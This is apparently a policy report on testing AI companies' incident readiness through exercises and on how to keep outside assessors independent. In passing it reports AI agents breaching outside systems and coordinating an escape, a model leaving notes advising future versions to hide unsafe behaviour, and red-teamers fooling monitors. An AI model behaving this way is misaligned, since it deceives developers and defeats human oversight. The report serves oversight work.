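Some steps can only be tested with a partner. A rehearsal by OpenAI alone could not have shown how long its warning would sit unread in Services Australia's mailbox. A joint exercise would let both the company and the government agency find out whether the warning reaches someone who can act on it.

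### An invented exercise

The company in this example, Larkfield AI, and all the results are invented. Larkfield's readiness plan sets a time limit for each step of the response to an alert about one of its internal systems. The company hires outside assessors to test the plan at night. Only three people at Larkfield know about the exercise: the chair of the board, the head of internal audit, and a security manager who can stop it at any moment with a phone call. The chief executive doesn't know, because her decisions are part of the test.

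The exercise begins at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, when the engineer on duty gets an alert that an AI agent permitted to work only on Larkfield's own code appears to have entered a university's computer system. The assessors have invented the incident and written the records that staff will find. The job that staff would have to shut down is harmless, and Larkfield can do without it. Contacts at the university and at the state's emergency management agency have agreed to take part.

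The table gives all times from the first alert.

| Step | Limit in the plan | First exercise | Retest after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer confirms the alert** | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| **Safety officer hears of it** | 30 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 22 minutes |
| **Somebody decides to stop the system** | 1 hour | 2 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| **Engineers complete the shutdown** | 1 hour 30 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 28 minutes |
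| **State agency hears of it** | 24 hours | 40 hours | 9 hours |
| **University hears of it** | 24 hours | Not within 48 hours | 20 hours |

The engineer responded quickly but called the person on the contact list, who had moved to another team in the spring. It took almost an hour and a half to reach the right safety officer. The officer had written authority to stop any system but wanted the agreement of the chief executive, who was on a flight. After another 75 minutes, the officer gave the order alone. Engineers then completed the shutdown in 20 minutes, faster than the plan required, but the earlier delays meant it still came far too late.

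In the morning, Larkfield's lawyers asked that nobody contact outsiders until they had a full account of what the agent had accessed. Larkfield told the state agency on Wednesday evening, which missed its own deadline but would have met the 72-hour limit in the new Illinois law. When the assessors ended the exercise after 48 hours, nobody had told the university.

The assessors grade a finding as critical if the failure could defeat the plan by itself, major if it caused staff to miss a limit, and minor if it did neither. They report two critical findings: the safety officer hesitated to use a power the plan provided, and nobody was responsible for warning the victim. The outdated contact list is a major finding. A minor one is that two people kept separate logs with slightly different times. The assessors also record that the shutdown worked, so that Larkfield doesn't spend money replacing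 it.

Larkfield has to name a person and a deadline for each fix, much as a European bank would. Within a week, the chief executive writes to all duty staff that the safety officer can stop a system without anyone's agreement. The contact list now updates automatically when somebody changes jobs. One manager becomes responsible for sending outsiders a first warning within 24 hours, even if the facts are incomplete.

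For the retest, the assessors use a different scenario on a night when different people are on duty, so Larkfield can't succeed by having the same staff repeat what they learned. The decision still comes ten minutes late, so the assessors keep that finding open but lower it from critical to major. They close the other findings, although one successful exercise is weak evidence of how the next will go.

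Before the exercise, Larkfield's plan would have looked good to a compliance reviewer. It named a safety officer, gave them the power to act and set a deadline for every step. The hesitation showed only when the officer had to choose between stopping the system and waiting for the boss.

Judging a company only on response times could also encourage it to shut systems down at the first alert, whatever the evidence, because doing so would meet every limit. Staff would soon start to ignore alarms that kept interrupting their work for no reason. Some exercises should therefore have an innocent explanation that careful staff could find, so that the correct decision is to leave the system running.

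### When staff prepare for the test

Staff who expect an exercise will behave better than usual. The European Commission says it keeps bank tests secret because defenders who know about a test are likely to be more alert. Banks refer to the test by its code name where possible, and the control team must consult the authority before involving any defenders.

An AI company could take an approach between the bank's secrecy and the nuclear plant's notice by telling staff that an exercise will take place in the next three months without giving the date. Staff would then have a reason to correct the contact list and read the plan, both of which have lasting benefits. The company would also find it harder to have its best people on duty for the exercise, because it would have to keep them there for three months.

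Assessors can also compare response times during the exercise with those on ordinary nights. If staff usually take 40 minutes to answer a real alert but took four during the exercise, they probably knew about it.

### When the exercise does damage

The ECB warns that a test on live systems could crash a critical system, or could lose, change or disclose data. The control team therefore has to assess the risks beforehand and keep reviewing them, and its leader can suspend the test if it threatens serious disruption. Outside testers must have insurance. They may not deliberately interrupt critical functions or attack systems outside the agreed scope. At the end they have to remove any malicious software they installed and tell the bank which accounts they got into.

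During a mock attack, a nuclear plant keeps a second set of guards on duty in case a real attack comes at the same time. An AI company would similarly need a second team to watch for real alerts while the first team responds to the exercise.

Assessors shouldn't provoke a real AI agent into misbehaving to make the exercise realistic. Even professional testers can lose control of the conditions, as Irregular did in July 2026. False records and a harmless job are enough to test how people respond.

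Stopping a large training run is the hardest action to rehearse because the interruption could be very expensive. In most exercises, an executive could give the order to stop, and engineers could then shut down a smaller job for real. Engineers could time the full procedure on a large run when they have to interrupt it anyway, such as for maintenance. An executive may find it easier to order a shutdown that costs nothing, but assessors could reduce this problem by not telling the executive which job is being stopped until the exercise is over.

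### When nobody imagined the emergency

An exercise can only test a company against scenarios that somebody thought of. According to Lyman, people concerned with nuclear security before 2001 worried mainly about vehicle bombs and ground attacks by armed groups, but the September 11 hijackers used airliners. The NRC later made its design basis threat tougher, but Lyman says it has never required plants to defend against jets or drones. A plant can therefore do well in every exercise and still be vulnerable from the air.

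Practical limits narrow the scenarios further. NRC staff plan to stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings, and to examine them in other ways. They also want to use a scoring system, which the industry is developing, to cap how many of the threat's features a single attack may combine. The staff argue, perhaps rightly, that the cap will make the mock attacks more realistic and keep them within what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to handle, but real attackers won't be bound by it.

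The European rules reduce dependence on a single scenario author. They require the people who research the threats to be separate from the testers, even if both work for the same firm, and the proposed scenarios to involve different attackers and methods. The US Department of Energy instead chooses scenarios for each of its nuclear sites from a catalogue approved for that site. AI companies could share such a catalogue, which would make their results easier to compare. They would still need some scenarios from outside it, or staff would learn the catalogue.

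The European limit of one speculative scenario would suit an AI company less well than a bank, because banks have decades of real attacks to learn from, while a readiness plan concerns systems that mostly don't exist yet. The incidents of 2026 provide material for at least one realistic scenario, such as an agent that enters an outsider's computer system. The other scenarios should probably go further than anything that has happened. For example, one could involve a model that appears to be sabotaging the company's safety research.

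Assessors could also borrow the leg-up by assuming that an earlier defence has failed. Most exercises begin with an alert, as Larkfield's did, but in the Medicare case nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for weeks. An exercise could instead begin when somebody finds an old breach in the records. Staff would have to work out what else the system had done since, whether it was still doing it, and whom they should already have told.

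## Who could conduct the review

Assessors running an exercise like Larkfield's have to forge convincing computer records and then work out why a safety officer waited 75 minutes for permission that the plan didn't require. Professional AI model testers are probably good at forging the records, but few have trained to investigate why people acted as they did.

### Skills beyond machine learning

A readiness review needs security specialists to find out whether someone could steal the model weights, or whether an AI system could get past the people and software monitoring it. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring early in 2026, its researcher posed as a misbehaving AI system and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the monitors. But the monitors couldn't see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have exposed the attack almost immediately. Current models do their hard thinking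 in readable text, so METR concluded that they would find the same attack very difficult.

Emergency managers may notice different problems than machine learning researchers would. A researcher who read Larkfield's plan might ask how engineers shut down a job across thousands of chips, while someone who had run a hospital's response to a power cut would be more likely to call the number on the contact list to check that someone answers.

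Specialists in organisational safety study why competent people in well-run organisations let accidents happen. They would ask what happened to the last Larkfield employee who stopped something without asking the boss. If that person had lost a promotion, the chief executive's letter about the safety officer's authority would not be enough.

The team also needs investigators. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that tracks OpenAI's promises about its corporate structure, lists decisions that staff had to make around the attack on Hugging Face, including how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do on discovering that models were coordinating an escape, and how soon to resume work after a partial fix. The agents' transcripts can't show why staff made those choices. An investigator would save the staff's messages before anyone deleted them, interview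 people separately, and compare their accounts with the records.

### What the companies promised in September

AI companies committed to more outside scrutiny in September 2026, mostly without saying which of these skills it would involve. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing "embedded evaluators", outside assessors who work temporarily inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

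On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also promised an internal team to check the controls, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

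This clause covers more than model testing. An assessor could use it to find out whether an alarm about a misbehaving agent reaches the engineer on duty. But the clause concerns controls the company already has, so if a company has no procedure for warning victims, an assessor who sticks to the wording has no procedure to check.

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the Accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it. The Accord names no auditors and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets no common testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of this kind, so she has an interest in strict rules about who may do them. But she is right to point out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the signers didn't define who qualifies as an assessor, so two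 companies could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour.

### Consulting and accounting firms

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, embedded evaluators can observe training, speak with staff, and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies already have a joint business selling AI to other firms, which raises questions about Accenture's independence.

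Large professional firms have the staff for a long review and are used to examining how companies are run. Desai argues that her profession has spent decades developing rules on competence, independence and quality control. Its members know how to sample records and trace a decision back to the person who made it. She accepts that neither auditors nor technical testers are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

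Some organizations have begun to combine audits with technical testing. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, recently joined with AIUC, which certifies AI agents, to offer both in a single package. Accountants examine a firm's security and other controls, and technical testers test its agents every quarter.

The main danger with an accounting firm is that it will only check whether the paperwork is in order, which would not have revealed the hesitation at Larkfield. A firm could correct this habit by hiring people who run exercises, but the company commissioning the review would have to ask for them.

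### Nonprofits that refuse payment

METR has the strongest record of any candidate. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Its list of model tests goes back to GPT-4 in March 2023. METR doesn't charge for assessments, so a company can't threaten to withhold payment, but it does depend on companies for access.

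The arrangement that put six METR employees inside Anthropic in October has the widest scope of any that autumn. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, reports that it covers Anthropic's models, safety practices and approach to managing risk. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to regulators keeping permanent inspectors inside the largest banks.

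Anthropic is setting up a three-tier system for assessors. METR is the only one so far in the top tier, and SecureBio is in the lowest, which is for narrow reviews. It is unclear how this affects Accenture, which had been promised similar access a month earlier.

METR won't necessarily review a company's readiness just because it has access to the company. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, makes proposals on three subjects: what internal incidents reveal about the models' alignment, whether AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. These are important for a readiness plan, but an outsider couldn't learn from them whether the board can reach a decision overnight.

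METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how little time even a trusted assessor may get. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That gave them at most 18 person-days on site to examine an attack involving hundreds of agents.

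They coped by giving much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this. Their published report mainly covers how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, so somebody still needs to examine the staff decisions that Not For Private Gain lists.

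### Specialist institutes and OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three more specialised organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Specialists can examine a subject in more depth than a general auditor. Their weakness in a readiness review is that each covers only the part of the company it knows how to examine.

Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for "subversion", meaning attempts by models to work covertly against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives a reason to look, reporting that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to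 leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will get training data and code, and will be able to query unfinished versions of the models.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including anything the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope. The test would build on earlier work listed in METR's *Updates*, in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

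Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and the results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

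| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Does it cover the organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic and Accenture** (September) | Training, deployment and how staff build models | In part, through access to staff |
| **White House Accord** (September) | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | In part, but only controls that exist |
| **Anthropic and METR** (October) | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Yes, though METR has announced no review of emergency plans |
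| **OpenAI and Apollo Research** (November) | Signs of subversion in training, tests and internal use | Very little |
| **OpenAI and METR** (November) | One large training run, and monitoring if they agree on terms | Only if the monitoring test goes ahead |
| **OpenAI and Transluce** (November) | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not in the first six weeks |
| **OpenAI and Goodfire** (November) | The inner workings of models during training | No |

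OpenAI describes these agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is plausible for the parts about monitoring and detection. But Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. A second, eight-week assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold in early 2027 would come closest to such a check, because Transluce would learn how test results influence decisions to release models.

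The agreements also give the assessors less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read staff messages on Slack. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate, given Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

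OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Its caution about Slack is understandable, since many of the messages presumably have nothing to do with safety. Assessors may not need the messages to study one training run, but in a readiness review they would be among the best evidence available, as they would have been in the Medicare case.

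### Government institutes

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), don't depend on AI companies for business. They are also well placed to arrange joint exercises between companies and government agencies. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its work with both has led to concrete improvements in its systems.

So far the institutes have mostly tested models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one UK AISI test as covering misalignment threats, such as whether a model tries to preserve itself or notices that it is being tested.

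Neither institute can insist on seeing more, because OpenAI works with both under voluntary agreements. UK AISI also could not make the company wait while it checked the fix to GPT-5.5. Public bodies aren't always open about their standards, and outside readers can't judge an assessment without knowing the standards it used. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints about secrecy in the US government's approach to frontier models.

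State attorneys general have stronger powers. According to Not For Private Gain, they secured commitments from OpenAI on safety decisions like those surrounding the Hugging Face attack. ITPro reports that California sued the company in November, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Lawyers in such a case can ask a court to make the company hand over internal messages. But a lawsuit usually comes after something has gone wrong, and a company that expects one has good reason to write less down.

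### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a "regulatory market". A government would set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that didn't achieve the results. Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a related scheme of licensed "independent verification organisations".

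Licensing private verifiers to compete for this work could suit the parts of readiness that are easy to measure. A government might require companies to warn the victim of a breach within 24 hours and let the verifiers work out how to test compliance. It would be much harder to define what counts as good judgement in an emergency that has never happened. Companies would also have a reason to choose the most lenient verifier, so the government would have to watch the verifiers closely and be willing to revoke their licences.

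California legislators took up parts of the idea in 2025. An early version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and a certificate would give developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. Because SB 813 mainly covers products and AB 1405 covers auditors' conduct, whatever they audit, neither would by itself require a company to show an outsider its emergency plan.

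### Rival companies

Employees of other frontier AI companies could conduct the review, since they know more than other outsiders about running such a company. An engineer from a rival would know roughly how long it takes to stop a large training run, and would be hard to fool with a vague answer. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, in what OpenAI (2025) called a first-of-its-kind exercise.

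A rival company conducting the review would learn what the reviewed company least wants a rival to know, such as which of its defences are weak and what would make it pause. The rival might use this information, or might review the company leniently in the hope of getting the same treatment next year. It would be safer to use former employees who have been away from the industry for a while, or to have companies exchange only the scenarios and timings from their exercises.

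### Staff and money

*How do you measure an AI boom?* in the Indian Express described METR in April 2026 as a nonprofit of 30 people. In October, METR assigned six people to Anthropic alone. Assigning six to each of the four companies it assessed in the spring would take 24 people, most of its April staff, although it has hired since.

Outside evaluators have more funding than they used to. In 2024, a group of donors committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities (RAND, 2024). By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. This is still small by the industry's standards. OpenAI's search of its own records for incidents, at $500,000 a day, would use up $71 million in less than five months. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about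 70 times what METR had raised.

Even with this money, Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers. It competes with AI companies for the same people. Tom's Guide repeats an estimate from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people are working towards AGI and fewer than 200 specifically on its safety. Such round numbers from a film aren't reliable, but the gap would still be large if the estimate were wrong by a factor of five.

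A readiness review may be easier to staff than a programme of model tests, since many of the people it needs don't work in AI. Fire services, hospitals and airlines employ people who know how to run an emergency exercise or investigate an accident. They would have to learn what a training run is, but that would take much less time than turning a novice into a machine learning researcher.

### Why one body may not be enough

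No single candidate has all the necessary skills. METR can test whether an agent evades its monitors, but it has no comparable record in emergency management. Accenture can interview a board, but it would need Faculty or someone else to interpret a training log. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia for this reason, and METR's work with RAND and with Redwood provides small precedents.

A consortium should have a lead assessor who is responsible for the whole plan. In its November agreements, OpenAI chose four capable organisations and gave each a separate subject, but nobody has the job of checking whether the parts work together. If Apollo found in January that a model was undermining its developers, Apollo could report how detectable the behaviour was, but none of the four agreements would cover who at OpenAI would act on the report or how quickly.

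A readiness team could be fairly small: a lead with investigative experience, two or three people from an organisation such as METR, a security firm to play the attacker, an emergency manager, and an accountant or lawyer to go through the records. Involving more organisations means that more people could leak the company's secrets, and that each organisation is more likely to assume another has checked something. So the lead would have to decide early who sees what, and write down who is responsible for each part of the plan.

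### Private or public assessors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to do the work under public supervision. They argue that governments can't be relied on to have all the expertise, staff and speed required. The auditors would themselves be audited by a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would have the final say on the body's standards, and a bad auditor could lose its accreditation. Auditors could earn different grades of certificate and endorsements for particular specialities, which might help a readiness reviewer show competence in running exercises.

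Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get some of the assessment work. The paper's argument about expertise is still hard to dismiss. METR already supplies technical help to the European AI Office, so at least one public body has found a private assessor's skills useful.

Some advocates want a larger public role. The advocacy newsletter secureainow, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, argues that the United States didn't wait for a reactor to melt down before creating a nuclear regulator that could inspect plants and see proprietary information. A public inspector doesn't need the company's business or goodwill. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change this. Illinois will have such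 a mandate from 2028, but most arrangements made in autumn 2026 depend on the companies' consent.

The nuclear example also gives reasons for caution about relying on a public body. The NRC has had the power to inspect plants for decades, yet it plans to let them run their own mock attacks after 2028. A public body can come under pressure from the industry it regulates, and there may then be no competing reviewer to expose its failings.

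Assessors' legal powers probably matter more than whether they work for the state. UK AISI, a public body, couldn't test OpenAI's final safeguards, while METR, a private one, got six desks inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to provide them. A law could give either kind of assessor the right to enter. Private teams could then do most of the technical work, with a public body choosing them or at least rejecting unqualified ones. OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI that would evaluate frontier systems and support independent assessors.

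## What makes an assessor independent

An assessor can be independent of a company in some ways but not others. METR takes no payment for testing AI models, so a fee can't influence its results. But when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. METR disclosed this requirement in a note above the findings.

An assessor's independence depends on who chose it, who is paying it, and whether it sells the company anything else. It also depends on who decided what the assessor would examine, whether it can speak to any employee and read any record it needs, and who has the final say over what it publishes. Its staff may also have worked for the company or hope to work there. Each of these factors can distort a review even when everyone involved is honest.

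### Choosing and paying

A company that chooses its own assessor can avoid the strict ones. Brundage and colleagues don't want auditors' pay to depend on their findings, but think this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to bring more work next year. Unpaid assessors have a similar worry that an unfavorable report could lose them access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

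The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there that were likely to pollute had to commission a yearly audit of their emissions from a private firm, which they chose and paid themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report a two-year trial that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, while the rest kept the old one.

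Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were randomly assigned and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under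 the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

The researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The trial also concerned something a second team could measure again, by putting a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later. A second assessor can't recheck how a company responds to a surprise emergency in this way, because the company would already know about it.

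Even so, AI companies could copy much of the system. A public body, or a nonprofit that no company controls, could draw the assessor at random from a list of qualified teams and pay the fee from a fund that all the companies contribute to. With only a handful of qualified teams, the draw would have little randomness, but the company would no longer pick its own assessor. A second team could interview some of the same staff, recalculate response times from the logs, and read the original of every tenth document that the first team cited.

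Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, at least at the two highest assurance levels. They want research into alternative funding to begin urgently, with progress by the end of 2026.

A company can influence who assesses it even after agreeing on an organisation. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's November agreements in many cases let it approve each member of an assessor's team. Background checks are reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a company that can reject people without giving a reason can also exclude someone for asking awkward questions in an earlier assessment.

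### Competing for clients

Keller Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competition will make assessors faster and cheaper, rather than better as some people hope. Scholl, who studied the economics of AI at RAND, was responding to proposals for licensed private verifiers. In the version he criticises, AI developers that volunteered to take part would each need a certificate from a verifier they chose, and would gain some protection from lawsuits.

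His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate how safe each package was. If an employee at one agency doubted that a package deserved the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a competitor more willing to give it. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, had later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006.

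The government had certified the agencies, as it would certify the AI verifiers. According to Scholl, certification did little to restrain them because any penalty for an unsound rating would come about a decade later and never be large enough to threaten the agency's survival. An agency that refused to give one would have lost customers immediately. Accounting has a similar problem. An accounting firm for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was fined only $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left.

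Scholl adds that customers may not push verifiers to be strict. Someone buying a building wants it to meet a demanding fire code because they would be inside it. Some buyers of AI, however, might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier because they would see that developer as focused on useful features. If the developer's system caused a disaster, most of the harm would fall on other people.

Supporters of licensing have an answer to part of this. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, argues that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from politics. Supporters also expect competing verifiers to improve the science of testing, which still needs a lot of work. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that a single test isn't enough because an AI system can respond differently to the same input and may change with every update.

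The threat of losing a licence could also keep verifiers careful, but only if somebody discovers their mistakes fairly soon. A mistake about readiness may stay hidden until a real emergency. The repeated measurements in Gujarat avoided this delay by revealing a false reading within weeks, long before the pollution harmed anyone enough to cause a scandal.

Random assignment, which reformers discussed as a remedy for the rating agencies, would remove competition for clients, but a regulator could still reward good work. The auditors in Gujarat could earn more for accuracy even though no plant could choose them. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods, but this criticism is more convincing against a licensing scheme in which companies choose their verifiers and nobody repeats a sample of the work.

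### Other business with the company

An assessor that also sells the company other products or services could lose that business, as well as its assessment fee, if it upsets the company. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

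In 2004, the American nuclear industry's trade body chose the security company Wackenhut to run the mock attacks that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used to test nuclear plants. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants. The US Government Accountability Office told Congress that September that this raised questions about the attackers' independence. The attackers had reason to go easy on Wackenhut's guards, who were their colleagues, because exposing weak guards might lose the company a contract.

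There was already some reason for suspicion. Earlier that year, the Department of Energy's inspector general had reported that two Wackenhut guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had been allowed to see computer simulations of a 2003 mock attack shortly before it took place. Even if every attacker at the civilian plants did their best, outsiders had less reason to trust a good result, because they couldn't tell whether the guards had performed well or Wackenhut had made the attack easier. In 2005, Congress required the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect its exercises.

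Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the same question. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, nine months before Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Because Accenture is large, it would depend less on an evaluation fee from Anthropic than a small firm would. But if it found Anthropic unprepared for an emergency, it would be publishing bad news about a partner whose products it helps to sell. Marc Warner, who runs the Accenture business leading the work, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic accepts that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting.

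Six days after Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). By October it had more than 200 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Minimum Conditions* would bar evaluators from having other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, which on its face would exclude Accenture. It would also bar AI companies from owning or governing evaluators, and evaluators from accepting any reward that depends on their findings. Specialist evaluators stand to gain from excluding consulting firms, but financial auditors have worked under similar rules for years.

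An assessor that sells only assessments can still depend too heavily on one client. In other industries, regulators often start to worry when a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below those limits, because there are so few frontier companies. A firm would need ten clients paying equal fees to keep each at 10%. Firms could get closer to the limits by also testing less advanced systems or taking work outside AI.

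Barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time would make this worse. Reuters says the idea came up in the companies' negotiations with evaluators. It would reduce the risk of an evaluator carrying secrets to a rival, but a small firm might then depend on a single company for all its embedded work.

### When a company tests itself

The EU's rules for financial firms include a compromise that AI companies might find useful. Under DORA, the largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use external testers. Other financial firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, after checking that the firm has enough people and has avoided conflicts of interest in planning and carrying out the test. Even then, someone outside the firm must research the likely attackers, and at least every third test must use external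 testers.

The rules also require testers to have a good reputation and experience of this kind of attack, and either to hold a certificate or to follow a formal code of conduct. The bank still pays external testers, so DORA doesn't remove that conflict of interest, but the authority's own test managers follow the whole exercise and would probably notice if the testers weren't trying very hard.

An AI company could run small exercises with its own staff several times a year and bring in outsiders for the main one. Internal testers know where the old code is and which colleagues are hard to reach. But the company decides their promotions, which may influence what they report, so their results alone shouldn't count as an external review.

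### Scope, records and staff

A company can agree to a review and then define it so narrowly that the reviewer is unlikely to find problems. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and widen the scope during the work, since many problems become visible only once an audit has begun. OpenAI lets METR set its own priorities within one large training run, but METR can't choose to examine a different run. OpenAI admits that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.

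An assessor may itself narrow the scope by concentrating on the company's claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes evaluations that try to verify or disprove what a developer says about the safety of its systems. This provides something definite to test but, like a compliance review, can miss whatever the company never claimed.

Assessors also need a way to detect missing records. During METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the third and last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. A less experienced team, or one without a third visit, might have unknowingly based its report on the incomplete set.

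OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets the company withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. These reasons are legitimate but broad. The assessor should be able to list in the report what it asked for, what it didn't get, and the company's stated reasons. Brundage and colleagues propose that an independent mediator settle disputes over access quickly, so that they don't use up the time for the audit.

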